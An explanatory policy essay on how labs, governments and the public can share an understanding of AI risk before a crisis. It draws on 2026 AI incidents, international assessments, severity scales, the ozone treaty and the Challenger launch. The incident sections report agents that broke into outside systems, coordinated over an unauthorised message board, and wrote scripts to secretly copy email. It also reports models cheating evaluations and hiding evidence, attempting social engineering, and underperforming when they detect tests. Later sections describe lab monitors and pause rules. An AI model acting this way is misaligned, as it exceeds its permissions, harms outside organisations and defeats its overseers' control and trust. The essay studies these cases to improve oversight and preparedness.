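# Building shared understanding of AI risk among labs, governments and the public before a crisis

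## What has to be understood before a crisis, and by whom

Shared understanding of AI risk means that the people who would have to act in an AI crisis already know the same facts, use the same terms and know whom to call. In a crisis, serious harm is under way or imminent, and people must decide faster than normal procedures allow. Those who would have to act include staff at labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and officials in ministries, regulators and foreign governments. The public also needs to be included, because people are more likely to follow emergency measures when they understand the reason for them.

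Such a crisis could begin in different ways. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the London institute Chatham House, follows the 2025 International AI Safety Report in separating three sources of harm. The first is malicious use, such as a small group engineering a pathogen with a model's help. The second is malfunction, such as cascading failures in a power grid that an AI system controls. The third is systemic failure, in which the main model providers go down together and bring down the banks and hospitals that depend on them. The paper mainly argues that a crisis may produce governance where foresight has not, but it also points out that crises leave less time for decisions. Officials and executives then have to learn whatever they don't already know while the harm spreads.

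Much of the evidence about these dangers comes from model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. When testing for dangerous skills, evaluators often switch off the safeguards used in the public version to measure the underlying ability. A safety framework is a document in which a lab sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop. An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the American centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026).

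All of these have known weaknesses. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that outsiders validate little of the labs' own testing and that a model may behave differently in testing than in use. It also found that the labs' frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating a risk.

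### The incidents of 2026

In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. Few people outside the field took much notice. This changed in July 2026 with a case involving AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to work through a long task on its own.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. Drawing on reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR, Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged messages, and around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did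 not know whose agent it was (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), which disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases as early as April. A fourth case followed in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). Meta's agents also reached an outside system during testing. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counted five known cases across the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July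 and August.

The October case involving Google differed in that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the experiment. It set about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and on 20 October they began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes that Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. The most recent disclosure concerns a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. On 18 November OpenAI revealed that some weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an overview of the year's events.

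The known damage was modest compared with the crises Wilkinson and colleagues describe. At Hugging Face the agents downloaded four private code repositories, and in the worst of Anthropic's July cases the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It is harder to establish how common such behaviour has become. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. That period includes the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, so part of the rise may reflect closer attention. The UK AI Security Institute has a better indication, although only from test conditions, where its testers saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

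### Three levels of shared understanding

At the lowest level of shared understanding, people hold the same facts. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not from 16 to 20 July. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not where the agent came from, and OpenAI had the agents but had not connected them to the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that by the time its staff made contact, Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work on its own.

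At the second level, people who agree on the facts may still differ on what would count as alarming. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and gave July as his example. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), treats the same events as a "warning shot", evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Anthropic described its own July cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's training to act as its makers intend. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Whether the July events meet that definition depends on how one treats the days when OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not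 know it needed to.

The dispute has practical consequences. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so two ministries could respond differently to the same report, with only one convening its crisis committee.

The third level is common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates the difference with a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but may think that no one else has. Once a student announces it to the class, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

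A hypothetical emergency shows why this matters. Suppose a lab, a ministry and a foreign government have each independently found out that a new kind of model can escape the environments in which labs test it. The useful response is for the lab to stop its own work and for both governments to stop everyone else's. If all three act, each gains 4 on some common scale. A party that acts while another holds back loses 6, because the lab has lost its lead to rivals, the ministry has raised an alarm that no one else supports, or the foreign government has revealed what its analysts know. A party that holds back scores 0. If a party believes that both others will act with probability *p*, its expected gain from acting is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.6.

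A party without the finding has no reason to act. If the ministry gives even odds that the lab has the finding, and separately even odds that the foreign government has it, the chance that both do is one in four. So *p* is at most 0.25, and the ministry waits. The lab and the foreign government reason the same way and also wait, so nobody acts even though all three have the finding.

Confidential briefings do not solve this. If a go-between secretly tells each party that the other two have the finding, everyone knows that everyone knows. But the ministry believes that it alone was tipped off, so it expects the lab to be still unsure whether the others know, and still waiting, and it waits as well. A second round of secret tips, telling each party that the others received the first, would only leave each unsure whether the others received the second. Reading the finding aloud to all three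 in one room removes the doubt. Even then, all three might hold back if each expects the others to, so they also need to agree on a response beforehand.

The argument has limits. Some steps are worth taking whatever others do, and a party needs only the facts to take them. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble, without waiting for anyone. Real people may also be unable to have strict common knowledge, which requires an endless series of conditions. Philosophers and economists have worked out weaker versions for that reason, and in the example each party needs only confidence above 0.6 that the others will move. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people manage by tracking a few layers of who knows what and by treating a publicly witnessed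 event as known to all. Participants in their two studies reasoned this way, though they sometimes stretched the inference too far or confused who knew what. De Freitas and colleagues connect such errors with bank runs and panic buying, so a public announcement can also coordinate people on the wrong action.

### Where knowledge fails to travel

Inside a lab, the researchers who read a model's test records see the earliest signs of trouble, while executives and security leads have the power to stop a run. At OpenAI in late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the faults it had found and let the cyber evaluations resume. The break-in at Hugging Face began six days later. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the leaders in charge had not known about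 the message board or understood what the agents' communication meant.

The imbalance is greater between a lab and its government. The lab has the test results and incident records, while the government has legal powers and knowledge of threats that no company can see. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. According to an explainer CNA published in September, no general rule in the United States requires a lab to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A lab could probably have kept an observation like the one from late May to itself without breaking a general disclosure rule. Yet governments can be among those affected. Carlson (2026) mentions in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that agents in training or evaluation also accessed Australia's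 Medicare statistics service.

Each lab also holds records that would help its rivals know where to look. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's public statement two days earlier. Its staff took a day to identify all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The oldest evidence dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved, had known that the environment was open to the internet. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might have started looking much later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

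Within a government, technical knowledge is concentrated in the AI institute, while ministers, emergency planners and financial regulators hold the authority. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving help or access. Findings like this matter to banks and telephone companies as much as to AI specialists, but somebody has to pass them on. Wilkinson and colleagues want institutes to have a formal mandate to respond to crises, in addition to their advisory and monitoring work. They add that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are still largely unaware of AI's implications.

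Governments know most about the labs on their own soil, so most countries depend on what American and Chinese companies publish or what allies tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that both allies and rivals disagree over basic facts. Verification would help, but in their account China cannot accept any that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry. Neither country could therefore test much of a warning from the other.

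The public is furthest from the evidence, and what reaches it is often late or garbled. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July without giving an exact date for the attack. Neither company had given one by the time Fortune wrote about it that week, and the full technical report came out on 26 August. Figures can also get confused. The headline on Cross's article refers to ten organisations, but the article opens with five known cases. The ten in that passage is the UK institute's count of test runs, so the two counts may have been mixed up. Statements from a single company can also conflict in tone. In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls could overcome the problem its review had found. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, later put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The first statement was about test environments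 and the second about far more capable systems, but news readers get little help in seeing the difference.

### What is particular to AI

Other dangerous industries also keep secrets, and experts disagree in all of them. With AI, though, a company's private records may be the only evidence that anything happened, because victims may notice nothing, as in two of Anthropic's three July cases.

The evidence also goes out of date within months. When Anthropic began regular cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, it used 40 exercises in which the model hunts for a hidden piece of text. By mid-2026 it was testing whether models could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents had used such vulnerabilities against real systems. An official last briefed in 2025 would underestimate what models can do. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download,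 to reach comparable ability soon. The people able to cause an incident would then far outnumber the labs.

More information does not necessarily bring experts closer to agreement. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with them, or which warning signs are best to watch. People who want officials to act before a crisis cannot wait for experts to settle these questions. They have to say which evidence nearly everyone accepts and what should happen if the more worried experts turn out to be right.

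Preparation can help most with the speed of a crisis. More than 50 agents had found the July message board within hours of its creation, and the break-in at Hugging Face was over six days before OpenAI's alarm went off. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor during its investigation to the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is too little time to explain a model evaluation to an executive who has never heard of one, let alone a minister. OpenAI eventually aims to have a shutdown procedure for severe cases that runs without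 any human decision.

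## Agreeing on facts, terms and levels of severity

Staff who have 30 minutes to judge an alert cannot also settle which studies to believe or what counts as serious, so they need agreement on both beforehand. Governments usually reach such agreement through a joint assessment, in which experts review the published evidence and summarize it for officials in many countries.

### Who writes, who reviews, who approves

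The founders of such a body have to decide who picks the authors, who may comment on drafts and whether governments approve the wording. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set its questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary can hardly dispute it in the next negotiation. But approval takes time and makes the summary somewhat less candid, since a delegation can hold out for a weaker sentence. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that climate politics has made approval harder. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, less than one IPCC cycle ago.

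The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for AI. An advisory council would aim for consensus but could amend and approve a report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. No single member could block a finding, although a large bloc could still rewrite one. The two existing international AI assessments went further and left the text to the experts.

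| | Who picks the experts | Who settles the text | Time between full reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Scientists, but governments approve the summary | Six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers, states nominate advisers | The chair and writers | About a year |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The panel | One year |

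### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each participating state nominates one adviser. An adviser who still disagrees with the near-final version can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. States have chosen different kinds of advisers. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil nominated a university professor, according to the members' list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

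For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts to outside specialists. They then sent a consolidated draft to the national advisers, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The labs could comment on the draft but had no veto.

Government backing for the report is limited. Twenty-nine nations, including China, India and the United Kingdom, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States put its name to the 2025 edition but declined to do so for the second, although it commented on drafts. The governments that took part have not accepted the findings. Their nominees gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer says the text does not represent the views of any government.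 The writers can therefore be frank, but ministers remain free to ignore the report.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, but that leading systems still failed at simpler tasks such as counting objects in a picture. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable, because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

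The writers handle uncertainty mainly by sorting the evidence. They separate well-documented harms, such as those from AI-generated media, from risks known only through laboratory studies, modelling or theory, and they list gaps in the evidence. Where economists disagree about jobs, they give both positions. They use four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They call it "plausible" that progress will slow, continue or speed up. This is honest, but an emergency planner can't tell from it which case should get most of the budget.

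The larger weakness is the report's age. It appeared in February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The judgement may still be correct under the report's definition, because OpenAI stopped the agents, but an official who remembered only the conclusion would have been badly prepared for the break-in.

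### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call (United Nations, *FAQ*), and the Secretary-General chose 40, with no more than two of any nationality. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Russia and China in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Members serve as individuals, so the panel still has two Americans. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it.

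The panel's mandate is to report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. The Assembly excluded military uses, so the reports also leave out military aspects of chemical and biological weapons. An emergency planner therefore cannot assume that a military danger is minor because the panel has not reported it.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first, came out on 1 July, five months after the members were appointed. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The members affirm a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that agents already violate them. They also listed questions they could not yet answer confidently, including how much AI raises the risk of a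 deliberately caused pandemic and whether existing governance instruments work.

The panel can also issue thematic briefs between reports, with less scientific scrutiny. It published its first on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. That was fast for an international body, but an emergency would require a much faster response. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's conclusion that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never assigned, namely cheating on an evaluation and hiding the evidence.

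The UN definition of loss of control given earlier comes from that brief. It sets a lower threshold than February's report, requiring only that control be unreliable, not that there be no clear path to regaining it. Bengio chaired both assessments, which date from the same year. Officials who cite either should quote its definition along with the finding.

Some critics doubt the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report leaves open how the panel understands and secures its independence. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company. He also notes that governments never agreed on rules of procedure, so the panel must write its own. Industry members bring knowledge that few others have, so the sensible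 safeguard would be to publish who drafted and reviewed each chapter.

### The ozone layer

Ozone is the usual example of an assessment that led to action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them down and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same.

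Then the effort stalled, partly because the estimates kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent in 1976, more than 16 per cent in 1979 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Each side could quote a national study that suited it. In response, NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other agencies organised a single assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries.

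Diplomats signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without waiting for it. The convention committed states to do research and exchange data, but it set no limit on CFCs because the United States and the European Community disagreed about what to limit. The signatories agreed to negotiate a protocol, by 1987 if possible.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. A recheck of the data confirmed a hole the size of a continent.

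The joint assessment, published in early 1986, found that the amount of the two main CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in ten years. It projected an average ozone loss of about 9 per cent in the later 21st century if emissions continued at the 1980 rate. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, ran the same control options through their separate models and got similar answers. That September, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999.

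When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks deliberately left the hole aside for that reason, though it raised public concern. The scientific assessments gave delegations a shared range of likely ozone losses, so that they could argue about how much to cut.

The assessments probably would not have been enough without a change in industry. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed controls for years and had slowed its work on substitutes when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 American producers came to support international limits, and DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. The firms had already lost most of their spray-can business at home and feared new American rules that would not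 bind their European rivals. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue. In March 1988, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Protocol required its members to review the evidence at least every four years, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

Some of this carries over to AI. Rival governments can agree on data exchange, a timetable and regular reviews while they still disagree about limits, as they did in Vienna. Wilkinson and colleagues find that rules made after a crisis work best where institutions already exist. The ozone case fits this finding. The discovery of the hole added urgency, but the convention and the assessment were already under way.

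AI differs greatly from CFCs, however. Nobody has a substitute that does what advanced AI does without the danger, and for several labs AI is the whole business. Chemists could measure CFCs in the open air without DuPont's help, whereas, according to the United Nations report, government experts mainly get the AI test data that developers choose to share.

### Reporting a disagreement without hiding it

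Experts will disagree even when they have good data, and a summary that averages their views misleads. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which put its central milestone around the end of this decade. Averaging the two dates gives about 2040, which neither group forecast.

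The institute's panel and AI Futures forecast different events. The panel considered AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures milestone is a system that can take over all the programming at a leading lab, and such a system could arrive long before AI beats good lawyers or teachers at all of their work.

The date 2050 is also conditional. The panel's median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median year if they do. The chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80, or roughly 40 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that the date suggests when quoted alone.

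Definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures team expects AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work within a few years of the automated programmer, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Many on the institute's panel evidently do not. AI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had predicted, which gives those who expect slower progress some reason for caution. However, success in a contest with clear answers is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do every desk job.

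A briefing could say that one small group expects AI to do all of a lab's programming by about 2030 and most other mental work soon after, while a larger panel sees about a 40% chance that AI will outperform good professionals in every desk job by 2050. An official with a five-year plan should ask both groups how likely they think these developments are within five years, since groups whose medians are decades apart can still give similar answers.

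When the panel presented its September brief, Bengio similarly separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said experts disagree about the latter, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Marking each claim in a briefing as known or extrapolated takes little effort and shows a minister where further evidence could settle an argument.

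### What a severity scale can do

People can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about how alarmed to be. The nuclear industry rates events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

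Raters assess how much an event harmed people and the environment, how far it breached radiation barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. The highest of the three ratings sets the event's level. An event that hurt nobody can therefore still reach level 3 if no layer of protection was left to prevent an accident.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident predates the International Nuclear Event Scale, and experts rated it a 7 in retrospect. Japanese regulators rated the Fukushima accident a 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April. The French nuclear safety authority had already spoken publicly of a 6 by 15 March. For a month, people who compared the official rating with the news had reason to distrust one of them.

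The final rating also caused confusion because it matched Chernobyl's. Japanese agencies then estimated the release at 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, against about 5.2 million at Chernobyl. That roughly tenfold difference would be a whole level elsewhere on the scale, but INES stops at 7. INES works best for telling the public how significant an event was after the facts are established. Evacuation decisions need measurements and forecasts, which are available sooner and show where the danger is.

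### Rating an AI incident

AI has agreed terms for incidents but no equally accepted scale for their severity. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD has two further terms for more severe events. A serious incident involves death or other grave harm, and an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its capacity to cope. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare their records.

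Under these definitions, the break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, and the scripts that OpenAI's agent wrote to copy email but never ran were a hazard. But an ordinary copyright violation by a chatbot is also an incident, because the scale measures harm done and gives little indication of how close people came to losing control.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes a scale that grades loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. The scale runs from "deviation" through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

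An invented case shows how much the choice of scale matters. An agent being tested at a lab steals a hospital group's password, copies itself to a rented server and works there for nine hours. The hospitals' appointment system fails for two hours, but no patient comes to harm. The lab's monitoring detects none of this. The agent stops only because the server's owner notices an unpaid bill and switches the machine off.

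Under the OECD's definitions, this is an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure, but not a serious one. On the Apollo scale it is probably a deviation, the lowest grade, because the damage was small and the episode ended. Under the logic of INES, harm to people would score near zero, but every safeguard failed and the event ended by chance, which points to level 3, one step below an accident. If the lab's own monitor had cut the agent off after ten minutes, the rating would drop to perhaps 1 or 2.

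A ministry that relies on the harm ladder would file a report on the hospital case, while one that counts failed safeguards might convene its crisis committee. An AI scale should therefore publish separate ratings for harm and control. It also needs a rule on who rates an incident and when. If the lab holds the only logs, its first rating should be provisional, with a fixed date for an outside body to confirm or change it. AI has no unit like the terabecquerel, so raters will need a set of worked cases to keep their judgements consistent.

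### Measuring together

AI's closest equivalent to the Würzburg comparison is joint testing by government institutes. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network in November 2024. China is not a member. In a joint exercise, the members pick a model, agree on the tasks and scoring, run the tests separately and compare results. They began with a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models and by 2025 were testing agents in several languages.

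According to the United Nations report, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, so a test run only in English would falsely reassure Kenya or Singapore. Having two institutes run the same tests also exposes differences in method. They can get different scores from the same model because one allowed it more attempts or steps, and without a joint exercise each might attribute its score to the model alone.

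Shared testing practice is still incomplete. When the network met in San Diego before the February 2026 summit in India, participants agreed that institutes should test whole AI systems, including their tools, as well as the models inside them. According to the AI Security Institute, they had not settled how to do this or agreed on how flexible report templates should be. The gap in system testing matters because the danger in the 2026 incidents came from models with tools, internet access and, in OpenAI's case, hundreds of other agents to communicate with.

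Agreement between institutes is also weaker evidence than it was in Würzburg. Every institute will overestimate a model's ability if the model has seen the answers during training, and underestimate it if the model recognises the test and underperforms. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent overestimates, but each additional government that holds them makes a leak more likely. To detect underperformance, institutes need evidence from outside the test, such as records of how the model behaves in real use, and most of those records belong to the labs.

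## Getting a warning to the top of a lab

A worrying result in those records usually has to pass through several levels of a lab before it reaches anyone who can cancel a release or abandon a long training run.

### From the monitor to the board

At OpenAI, small detection programs monitor a model's internal activity as it writes each token (roughly a short word). When they detect something suspicious, automated investigators check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity.

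A finding about what a model can do takes longer to reach the top. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical", the level above, also needs them during development, so the group's judgement can also delay training.

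OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt even a release that the framework would allow.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied until February 2026, had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model could go ahead. The company appointed its co-founder Jared Kaplan as that officer in 2024. The two made the decision after receiving a written report on the model's capabilities, and shared their conclusions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned such decisions to internal councils.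 It named several that might be involved but no person who decides.

These routes work for a result that someone has already recognised as an alert or a capability finding. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed an unauthorised message board. The observation was odd but not obviously either of these, and it never reached the leaders in charge.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

NASA had more elaborate routes for warnings in 1986, and far more practice using them. On 28 January that year, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of one of the solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber is stiff and seals slowly when it is cold.

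Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, had worried about the joint for some time. Six months before the launch one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a memo that a failure could cost lives. On 27 January the engineers learned that the forecast for the night was about −8°C. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 12°C, more soot had blown past them than on any other flight. That evening 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida, joined a conference call. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 12°C.

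The Marshall managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said that gas had also passed a seal on a launch at 24°C, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. A colleague said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again to their own managers and stopped when they saw it had no effect. The senior manager present then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

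When the line reopened, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it instead.

Two higher levels of NASA still had to approve the launch. The Marshall managers told their own centre's director about the discussion the next morning, but they did not tell the officials at those levels because they regarded the question as settled. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

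The engineers had also presented their evidence badly. They showed only the flights with seal damage, some of which had launched in warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches below 18°C had damaged seals, compared with three of twenty at higher temperatures. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, later argued that a proper chart would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and his co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have all those temperatures that night.

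### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) focuses more on the five years before the launch. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could have survived worse, and kept flying. When later flights brought more erosion, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, and when gas got past the first ring, they relied on the second. In 1985 NASA formally listed the joint as a reason not to launch, and Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

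Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers reported the damage at the reviews before each flight, but every level passed a shorter version to the next, with fewer of the doubts. Nobody had to break a rule or conceal anything. On the last evening the engineers had only a strong suspicion, and the organisation was used to deciding on numbers.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, thought this let the managers off too lightly. He saw power as the decisive factor, since Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to satisfy their most important customer. Boisjoly and McDonald, who were both on the call, likewise said that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by making engineers show that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to show that it was safe.

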